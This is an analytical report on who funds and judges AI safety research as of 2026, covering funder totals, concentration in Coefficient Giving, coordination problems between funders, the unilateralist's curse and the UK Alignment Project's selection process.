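# Funding and Judging AI Safety Research: Coordination, Quality, Conflicts of Interest and Portfolio Design

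## Who pays for AI safety research and who judges it

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A few small institutes began it in the 2000s, and from the mid-2010s one philanthropic donor dominated its funding. As of late 2026, governments, science agencies, universities and the companies that build the systems also pay for it, and private funders expect to give well over $1 billion in 2026. These funders support many of the same organisations and sometimes pass money to one another. Some hold their wealth in shares of the companies whose products the research examines. It therefore matters who picks the projects, who checks the results, and what each of them stands to gain or lose.

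### Where the field begins and ends

Alignment research is the branch of AI safety research concerned with making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Robustness research aims to keep systems reliable when they meet unusual or hostile inputs. Evaluation measures what a system can do and tends to do, and security research deals with the theft of models and their use in attacks. A funding total for alignment research alone would leave out most of this work.

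Even the total for the whole field depends on what the person counting includes. The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) at $351 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds the field, gives $409 million for the same funder and year. Its compiler added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which is labelled more broadly as global catastrophic risks.

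The same difficulty is greater with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI. The foundation groups its relevant grants under "AI resilience". In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs that programme, divides it into defence against engineered pandemics, cyber-defence, AI model safety, and the effects of AI on young people. Only model safety is clearly AI safety research, and the foundation includes in it developing industry standards as well as testing and foundational research.

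Some work also shifts from safety research toward product development over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as alignment research and is now a routine step in building commercial chatbots. It can reasonably be classed as safety research or as product development, but classing it as safety research gives a far larger figure for company spending on safety.

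### Four tasks and eight kinds of funder

Funding research well involves supplying money, choosing projects, judging results and acting on them. One body may do all four. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI models, comes close to this with its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025. According to its *Grants* page, applicants first send an expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then spend about two weeks improving their full application with a "research sponsor" from the institute, which decides within another four weeks. Grants run from £50,000 to £200,000. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, based on reports on agreed milestones, and it may use the findings in its own model testing and its advice to government.

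Other arrangements divide these tasks between different people. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an agreement that gives Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to OpenAI's internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The four firms carry out the assessments, but OpenAI still decides what to train and release. Apollo has also received grants from a German foundation, so at least part of its money comes from outside OpenAI.

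Funders come in eight kinds, though some belong to more than one. A foundation gives away a donor's wealth through its own staff. Schmidt Sciences, for example, spends the money of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. A donor adviser recommends grants, but its wealthy clients make the final decision. Longview Philanthropy moves most of its money this way. Coefficient Giving does both. It mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures, but its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it also directed more than $200 million from other donors that year, across all causes. A regranting platform gives budgets to trusted individuals who make grants on a donor's behalf. Manifund, which publishes the funder bulletin, runs one where anyone can read every project proposal.

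Among public funders, a government AI institute such as AISI both tests models and funds outside work. A science agency has no models of its own to test and funds researchers through open competitions. For example, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs AI Forge with the defence research agency DARPA. The programme's current call offers American universities about $1.5 million per award for one year of work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

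Universities employ and house researchers but often depend on outside grants for their projects. For example, Schmidt Sciences awarded $500,000 to three Ohio State University faculty members for AI safety research, according to the university's *Event Recap* of a funding workshop.

The remaining funders are AI companies and the foundations linked to them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, employ safety researchers and sometimes fund outside ones. In 2026, Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences and others in a call worth up to $10 million for research on the safety of many AI agents acting together. Company-linked foundations, such as the OpenAI Foundation, are separate bodies whose wealth comes from a developer. The legal form of such a body affects how much outsiders can learn about it. The New Indian Express reports in *From Carnegie to Claude* that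 Anthropic is setting up its Public Benefit Fund as a limited liability company that it owns outright. Unlike a nonprofit foundation, such a company need not pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns, though Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities.

A single research group can draw on several kinds of funder at once. FAR.AI, a research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its main supporters in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a policy centre at Georgetown University, and a fund backed by an association of frontier developers.

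### The main private funders

The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026 for the nine private funders from which it expects at least $20 million this year.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation and donor adviser | $409m | about $1bn | Staff statements |
| OpenAI Foundation | Company-linked foundation | $0 | about $250m | Manifund's estimate from partial announcements |
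| Longview Philanthropy | Donor adviser | $60m | about $200m | Target on a hiring page, since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, also active in animal welfare | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with more than a dozen donors | no figure | $100m | Job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for the donor Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35m | $64m | Recommendations of its main round |
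| Lightcone Commons | Platform on which several funders share evaluators | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |

The rows add up to about $560 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but neither total is very reliable. Manifund calls many of the numbers best guesses, and its bulletin gives two different figures for the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, $40 million in the table and $25 million from its own grants database.

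Some money is counted twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. About $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund is counted in the Lightcone row and seems to be counted again in the bulletin's entry for that fund's successor. Manifund thinks such repeats are too small to change the total much, which looks right, since the ones it names come to millions or tens of millions of dollars. The uncertain estimates are a bigger worry. The OpenAI Foundation and Longview account for $450 million of the 2026 total, about a quarter, and neither has published a plan that confirms its figure.

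The OpenAI Foundation's spending is the hardest to determine. Its zero for 2025 covers AI safety only, since EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its grants for all purposes that year at about $41 million. In June 2026 Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. According to Manifund, which cites the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, the Foundation had approved more than $750 million across all its programmes by late September but had paid out nearly $200 million.

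Coefficient's numbers have a different weakness because they record commitments, some of which run for years. Its grant of $68 million to the research group Epoch AI covers three years, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research covers two. Its public database also lags. As of November it did not show the $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which Coefficient Giving calls its largest ever for AI safety. Recorded totals can also fall. The 2025 total on one of its two lists dropped from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in the autumn.

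### Public programmes and company spending

Public money is hard to include in such a table because governments tend to announce a budget for a whole programme. The British government announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia promised A$29.9 million over four. These sums pay for the institutes' own staff and testing as well as outside research. Even a government total may contain private money. The NSF's first dedicated programme offered $20 million over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that AISI runs with foundations and companies, also pools public and private money.

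Support in kind is even harder to add up. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing time to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The gift's stated value of $250 million over five years is Nvidia's own estimate for a product it sells.

The largest gap is in what frontier developers spend on their own safety teams. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no amount. One early outside estimate was about $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller firm Conjecture combined, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It was calculated by multiplying a guess at the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result for overheads. The guesses were loose (between 5 and 20 people at DeepMind), and the companies have grown enormously since.

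Computing costs make the estimate less certain, because safety experiments on large models can cost far more than the salaries of the people who run them. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of its computing power over four years, but outsiders cannot convert that share into dollars. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Public evidence does not show whether company spending is smaller than the private grants in the table or several times larger.

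### From one donor to many

Open Philanthropy became the field's main funder in the mid-2010s and has remained so under its new name. One of its largest early grants, $30 million in March 2017, went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Smaller funders followed: the Long-Term Future Fund in 2017, the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019, and the FTX Future Fund in 2022, which closed within months when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

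Governments began funding AI safety research in 2023, starting with the British taskforce and followed by a series of national institutes. A tally of 79 grants and programmes up to mid-2026, worth $764 million in all, includes about $415 million from philanthropies and $339 million from governments. Claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 rest on this tally, which supports them poorly.

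Governments lead only in the later years, where the tally's method favours them. It counts the multi-year budgets of the Canadian and Australian institutes in full. It also appears to count the whole Alignment Project as British public money, although foundations and companies paid for part of it. Yet it includes almost none of Coefficient Giving's recent growth. Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The total, $519 million, is more than all the government entries in the tally combined.

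Governments became a major second source of money for AI safety research from 2023, but there is no good evidence that they became the largest source and remained so. The figures for 2023 alone give that claim some support. Britain's launch budget of £100 million (about $125 million) exceeded the combined 2023 giving of Open Philanthropy (roughly $46 million for AI safety) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($33 million for all purposes). But a launch budget is not directly comparable to a year of grants.

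The third change is the growth of wealth from AI companies. EconoTimes reports that the OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into its Public Benefit Fund, and that its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two companies' listings to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

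Very little of this money has reached AI safety research so far. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and none of the pledges reserves a stated portion for safety. But other funders have already responded to the expectation of more money. Coefficient Giving cites the prospect of new philanthropic money as one of two main reasons for spending faster now. It says organisations need time to hire and plan, and it wants them to be large enough to use the money when it comes.

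### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, during this expansion. It belonged to EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good. The fund specialised in small grants, typically $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals and new groups. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth a total of just under $35 million. It had already shrunk from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025.

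In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the managers, writing in a personal capacity, gives three reasons for the closure. First, other funders now run large programmes for the same kinds of applicant. Second, the managers had other work that they thought more valuable, and one of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons. Third, grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy created legal and reputational risks for the parent charity, and the manager had begun to shape grant decisions around those risks.

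The same manager also doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the field's main constraint. In the manager's view, full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge, so the old fund relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research and a small part on grants. The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds opened to replace it, instead has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and its founders believe that dedicated staff will make decisions faster and more reliably. Neither announcement compares the outcomes of grants chosen in these two ways.

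EA Funds deliberately changed the fund's name. The departing manager argues that the old fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should earn its own record. About $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million goes to existing applicants and similar projects. The old managers still direct this money, most of which goes through the first Lightcone Commons round. The other $0.9 million is seed money for the new fund, which accepts applications at any time and expects most grants to be below $150,000. As of 1 November, the new fund's grants were not yet in the public database, and it had promised a first quarterly report by the end of the year.

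The change for small donors went beyond one fund. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the charity had relied since 2023 on the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund to allocate its donors' money for reducing catastrophic risks. The Emerging Challenges Fund is closing as well.

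## How one funder's choices affect another's

When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, Lightcone Commons took over its open applications. Manifund reports that a month later Coefficient Giving handed BlueDot Impact its grants for people moving into AI safety careers, along with money to support them. In both cases one funder's decision changed what another had to consider paying for. Funders coordinate when they take such effects into account, for instance by sharing their plans, dividing up the work or agreeing on who pays. Unlike in a merger, each funder keeps its own budget and can still refuse. Funders don't need to agree on priorities to coordinate, since two that disagree about most things can still share the cost of one project. Even funders with the same favourite project may fail to coordinate if each leaves it to the other.

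### Two funders and one project

Suppose funders A and B have $1 million each, and both value a project that needs exactly $1 million at 10, on some common scale of good done. Each also has a next-best use for its money. If both value A's next-best use at 6 and B's at 3, they have no conflict. B should pay for the project because its alternative is worth less. A can then fund its own alternative, for a total of 16, whereas the total would be 13 if A paid for the project.

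The conflict starts when the funders disagree about the alternatives. Suppose each funder values its own next-best use at 6 and the other's at 3. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's total value in A's judgement, and the second is its total value in B's.

| | B pays for the project | B funds its next-best use |
|---|---|---|
| A pays for the project | 10, 10 | 13, 16 |
| A funds its next-best use | 16, 13 | 9, 9 |

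If only A pays for the project, A counts 10 for it and 3 for B's alternative, a total of 13, while B counts 10 and 6, a total of 16. Each therefore prefers the other to pay. If neither does, each ends up with 9, less than the 13 it could have had by paying alone. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes this outcome, in which two donors fund their second favourites and their shared favourite gets nothing. If both pay in full, the second million adds nothing and each counts only 10.

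Displacement explains why neither funder wants to go first. If A would have funded the project anyway, B's grant frees A's million for A's next-best use. B has then in effect funded that use, which it values at 3, by giving up something it values at 6.

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) points out that both donors then have a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving grew, proposed that donors be open about their plans and split the cost. In the game above, an even split is worth 14.5 to each funder if half the money does half the good in the next-best uses.

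In a real case that year, GiveWell thought that SCI, a charity treating parasitic worm infections, could use at most $6.3 million, while a donor planning to give SCI $1 million put the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the gift, it would have recommended that others give $1 million less, and SCI would have ended with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, SCI would have ended with $7.3 million. They agreed on the midpoint, $6.8 million, so that the donor's honesty would not cancel the gift's whole effect.

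Hoffman's essay *GiveWell* compares the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The example above is not one, because a funder that expects the other to hold out still does better by paying (13 against 9). It would become one if each funder valued its own alternative at 12. Each would then get 15 if both held out and 13 if it paid alone, even though splitting the cost would give each 17.5. So funders who agree on the best project mainly need to settle who pays. If each prefers its own alternative, they need some assurance that the other will contribute.

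### Harmful projects and the unilateralist's curse

A different problem arises when a project would do harm and any one funder can start it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the most optimistic actor then decides for everyone. Suppose ten funders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one approves is about 65%. In general, with N funders and an individual error rate p, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even when no funder is selfish or biased, because funders make honest errors in both directions but only the optimistic errors lead to action.

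The same arithmetic can apply within a single funder. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people each approve early grants from their own budgets. Few of them will look at any one proposal, which limits the danger, but an applicant who can approach many of them needs only one to agree.

Giving every funder a veto creates the opposite problem, because good projects can be wrongly blocked. If each of the ten funders has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, and one rejection is enough to stop it, then good projects are blocked 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on some 30 to 35 disputed grants. In early messages, it said the panel could approve or veto grants. It has since said that this was wrong and that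 the panel only advises.

A majority vote falls between these extremes and protects against both errors. If six of the ten funders had to approve, the chance of backing the harmful project would be about 0.015%. Requiring only two approvals would cut the chance from 65%, when one approval is enough, to 26%, and still let through nearly every good project that all ten consider. But if only two funders look at a proposal, requiring both to approve gives each a veto.

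Bostrom and colleagues also offer a method for funders who cannot communicate. Each funder should ask what the project is probably worth if no other funder thinks it worth funding, because only then does its own decision change the outcome. In one version of their model, true values and the errors in actors' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. An actor should then proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54 when two actors could proceed, and above 1 when four could.

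These figures depend on funders' errors being independent, but AI safety funders share people and information. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and the head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. If ten funders all made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful approval would be 10% rather than 65%. The real figure is probably between the two.

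Funders also disagree about which projects are harmful. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a post by someone who makes small grants, calls interpretability research "mostly harmful to fund" on the grounds that it may reveal enough about models to make them dangerously capable before it reveals enough to align them. Yet Schmidt Sciences ran a call for interpretability proposals in 2026, and AI Forge's current call also covers the subject. A majority vote among funders would not stop this funding, while a veto would let one person end a line of work that many researchers consider central.

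History gives some reason to be wary of too much conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past progress often came from people who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case against them on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them in the right direction. Neither side counts how often such defiance helped or did harm. For funders, the argument for caution is strongest where a project could do damage well beyond its cost, since a grant for merely useless work wastes only the money and the researchers' time.

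### What other funders can learn from a refusal

A refusal gives other funders some evidence about a project's quality. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each funder misjudges 30% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. After one refusal, the chance that a proposal is good falls from 50% to 30%. After five independent refusals, it falls to 1.4%. But if the other four funders copied the first, their refusals add no information and the chance is still 30%, so an outsider who treats the five refusals as independent will be far too pessimistic.

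When funders copy one another's decisions, they also copy the mistakes. If five funders each have a 30% chance of refusing a good proposal and judge it independently, all five will refuse it about once in 400 times. If four of them copy the first, all five will refuse it 30% of the time. Shared judgement reduces the unilateralist's curse, but it also makes the whole field more likely to miss a good project.

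Many refusals have little to do with quality. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. grantmaking.ai, Manifund's platform for AI safety proposals, received 581 applications for its first round, and reviewers endorsed 91 of them. It had $1 million and funded 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects were not funded. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, problems with the process stopped some applications that evaluators had recommended funding, according to the head of the company that runs it. A funder that knows only that another funder refused a proposal cannot tell whether that funder judged the work weak or dangerous, or refused it for reasons like these.

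### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving's refusals matter most because it has the most money. Manifund's bulletin lists 13 private funders, and Coefficient accounts for $409 million of their combined $566 million in 2025, or 72%. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient out of about $1.85 billion, or 54%.

Much of that fall may not happen, because it depends heavily on unconfirmed figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. If the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million it announced in June and Longview repeated its 2025 total of $60 million, Coefficient's share would be 63%. Leaving out both funders would make it 71%. Counting by donor instead of by grantmaker raises the share a little, because Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, also pays for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to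 the first Lightcone round.

The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026) gives a much lower figure, putting Coefficient at 30 to 40% of all tracked funding "from any source". That wording covers more than the private funders in Manifund's bulletin, and the larger total lowers Coefficient's share. The essay also credits Coefficient with only $336 million since 2017, less than the $351 million that Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone. Elsewhere it gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011, which cannot be right because Coefficient directed over $1 billion across its causes in 2025.

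The lower percentage is therefore a poor guide to private giving today. A broader total would still be the right measure of who pays for AI safety research as a whole, but it would have to include frontier developers' undisclosed spending on their own teams.

Judgement about what to fund may be more concentrated than money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work in AI safety grantmaking. Manifund counts 43 of Coefficient's grant staff on AI-focused teams, which would be most of the profession if Hazell's range still holds. Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, according to its recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, and donors who follow that advice add money to the field but no independent judgement about how to spend it.

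### For and against a dominant funder

A funder with most of the money has little reason to wait for others to pay. In the two-funder game, a single owner of both millions would pay for the shared project and then for the better alternative. A large funder can also investigate an organisation once, where five smaller funders might each ask the same questions. In a recruiting post, Coefficient Giving claims to have more grantmaking experience in AI safety than anyone else. This is an employer describing itself, but Coefficient is the largest funder and has a long record, so the claim is plausible. Size and experience can also help a funder act quickly. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

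The unilateralist's curse is another argument for having fewer funders. A harmful project is much more likely to get funded when ten funders decide independently than when there is only one. But so is a good project, so the best number of funders depends partly on how many proposals are harmful and how many are merely weak. Having several funders does little harm if most bad proposals would only waste money.

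The main counterargument is that one funder's mistakes become the whole field's. Favaloro, a technical safety grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), admitted in an online comment that its grants in this area had depended too much on how many grantmakers it could hire. He added that when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. But a funder looking for projects it has missed may miss them again.

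Dependence on one or two grants can also make even a leading organisation's income unstable. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, as *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from its tax filing. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, drawing on its reserves. The filing does not show whether a donor withdrew or a large grant ended, so the drop is weak evidence that any funder made a bad decision.

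Applicants may also censor themselves. When an organisation's survival depends on one funder, its leaders have a reason to propose what they think that funder wants and to keep their criticism private. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites the founder of Coordinal Research, a group building safety tools, who described "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He argued that this pressure leaves the field short of the unusual work it most needs. Coefficient had declined his request for $1 million, so he has direct experience and a grievance. His account shows that the pressure exists for some applicants, but not how common it is.

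People who write about a funder can also depend on its money. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide that includes interviews with Coefficient's staff, discloses that Coefficient is the organisation's primary funder. It also warns that a shortage of grantmakers could delay spending new money by years.

### Coefficient Giving's case for more funders

Coefficient Giving wants the field to depend on it less. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it argues that its main partner, Good Ventures, will not support some excellent projects, such as certain conservative policy groups. It also admits to blind spots. For example, it was slow to see that more capable AI had raised the value of technical safety research, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making grants in that area.

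Policy groups have a further reason to want several donors, because the source of their money affects whom they can persuade. A group working on European policy, for example, gains from having recognisably European funders. Some grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any one source. For a group near that limit, $1 from a new donor lets Good Ventures add about $1 of its own, rather than displacing its funding. Good Ventures could have spent that dollar elsewhere, so the gain from it is the difference between what it does for this grantee and what it would have done in the other use.

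Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last AI safety dollar Good Ventures spends. Projects that Good Ventures cannot or will not fund are plausibly better than that last dollar, because donations to them don't replace Good Ventures' money. If Good Ventures would have funded a project anyway, a donation only frees its money for the next use, and most of the advantage disappears. Coefficient does not publish the calculation behind the range, and it has an interest in attracting donors. The range also predates the growth of Coefficient's giving to an expected $1 billion a year.

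*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says that a mix of funders helps FAR.AI keep its research independent and survive changes in what funders want. Having several funders offers little protection if one of them supplies most of the money, and the announcement does not say how much each gives.

### Coordinating without merging

The easiest remedies reduce repeated work. In a shared pipeline, funders see one another's applications. Lightcone Commons, for example, imports proposals from Manifund and grantmaking.ai. A common application lets a group write one description of its work for many funders. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes one, aimed at donors with $100,000 or more who lack inside access to proposals. Shared pipelines and common applications help new funders find projects, but neither determines which funder should pay. They may give funders more reason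 to wait, since each can see who else is considering the same project.

Publishing refusals would save funders from investigating the same weak proposal again, but it could also lead them to copy each other's rejections and hurt applicants whose proposals were only out of scope. Funders would reduce this risk by publishing their reasons, so that "no staff time" is distinguished from "likely to do harm", and by recording their own verdicts before reading another funder's. The case for sharing is strongest when a funder has found a specific danger, because that is when approval by one funder unaware of it would do the most harm.

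Funders can agree on shares to address the problem of each waiting for the others to give. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three ways for a large donor to act alongside many small ones. Good Ventures could wait and fill whatever gaps remained, but then small donors would learn that their gifts only reduced Good Ventures' own. It could match each gift, which would encourage small donors but let them decide where its money went. Or it could pay a fixed share regardless of what the others gave. GiveWell chose fixed shares and recommended that Good Ventures fund all of the most important gaps and half of the other good ones. GiveWell dropped this approach the next year, when Good Ventures began using an overall budget to set its gifts to these charities.

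Good Ventures' half share was a guess, and Hoffman argues that it was too low. He estimates that Good Ventures could afford about $500 million a year, while GiveWell's other donors gave about $40 million in 2015. If shares were proportional to means, Good Ventures' share would have been around 93%. His method measures ability to pay and doesn't account for how much small donors might give later if a large donor left more of the funding to them.

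Fixed shares can also bring displacement ("funging" in donors' slang) back over time, as *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out. If a large donor pays half of the gap each year and the unfilled part carries over, an extra dollar from a small donor shrinks the gap carried over by a dollar. The large donor then gives 50 cents less the next year, 25 cents less the year after, and so on, until the reductions total nearly a dollar.

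In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), the economist and GiveWell's co-founder discussed a compromise in which the large donor would pay half, wait for the others to give, and then cover part of the remainder according to a published rule. Ali knew of no theoretical work on this exact problem.

The dozen or so AI safety funders can negotiate directly, an advantage over GiveWell, which had to anticipate thousands of separate donors. They can also make their promises conditional, as Jaan Tallinn did when he offered $10 million to the first Lightcone round if others supplied another $10 million. Lightcone also addresses the problem of waiting by letting selected people make immediate grants and repaying them from the first money that the next round gives to the same project. Someone who funds a project early can then recover the money and use it again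 if the other funders also want to support that project.

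## Funds shared by governments, foundations and companies

Funders can go beyond exchanging plans and making conditional promises by jointly funding a single call for proposals. The Alignment Project, which AISI leads, is a useful example because AISI published the project's selection rules and first results, which show what the partners share and what each can keep for itself.

### Who joined the Alignment Project

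AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million and nine partners. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). The British public research funders UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also joined. The project offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of AWS computing credits, and private investment for companies working on alignment.

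In February 2026 six more partners joined the fund, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the new total at over £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), almost half of the £12 million increase and about a fifth of the total.

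The source of the rest is unclear. Canada promised up to C$1 million, but Manifund found no published amount for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example. It is also unclear whether the total includes the AWS credits. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, lists them as an addition to the original £15 million, while the government's announcement counts them as part of what that sum pays for.

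An organisation listed as a backer may not have contributed its own money. The government names Renaissance Philanthropy as a partner, but OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* mentions it only as helping to administer OpenAI's grant.

### From application to decision

Applicants first confirm that they are eligible. The lead applicant needs an employment contract with a university, nonprofit or company, so most PhD students cannot lead a project. AISI also checks each organisation's registration and finances.

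The applicant then sends an expression of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows up to 500 words on the research problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. To pass, a proposal must satisfy reviewers that it is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and that the team can deliver it.

Each shortlisted applicant then spends three or four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor, compared with two weeks in AISI's Challenge Fund. A separate panel assesses the finished application and makes recommendations, and a selection board makes the final decision. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), sponsors stay off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal may want it to win.

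This separation applies only to the second stage. The research sponsors also review the expressions of interest in the first stage, where most applicants were rejected. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, and the project funded 60 of those. AISI therefore rejected about 700 applications on the basis of some 1,200 words and a list of past work, and it gave those applicants no individual feedback.

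AISI's original timetable allowed one week between the deadline for expressions of interest and the shortlist. A short first stage has advantages, because it requires little work from applicants and AISI could not have coached 800 teams. But reviewers often disagree about which of several decent proposals is best, so the first stage probably eliminated some projects as good as those that won.

The design also gives AISI influence beyond its share of the money, because its staff read the first applications, help to shape the shortlisted ones and typically hold monthly calls with the winners. A partner that only adds money is in effect relying on AISI's judgement. That can be worthwhile for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has about one full-time member of staff and could not have screened 800 proposals itself.

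### The first round and the missing second

The 60 projects are in eight countries and cover fields including mathematics, economics, learning theory and cognitive science. If the whole £27 million went to them, each project received about £450,000 on average.

One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the project's advisory board. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. A team that includes economists from Yale and MIT is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or forget. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training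 will produce.

OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. It says it contributed because outsiders can explore ideas that fit no company's plans and that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. The spread of fields suggests that these grants did fund such work, but it doesn't show whether the projects will succeed. AISI recommended that they run for 6 to 24 months, so the longest could continue into 2028.

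In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer, and in March UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave the same date. By August applications were closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grant schemes.

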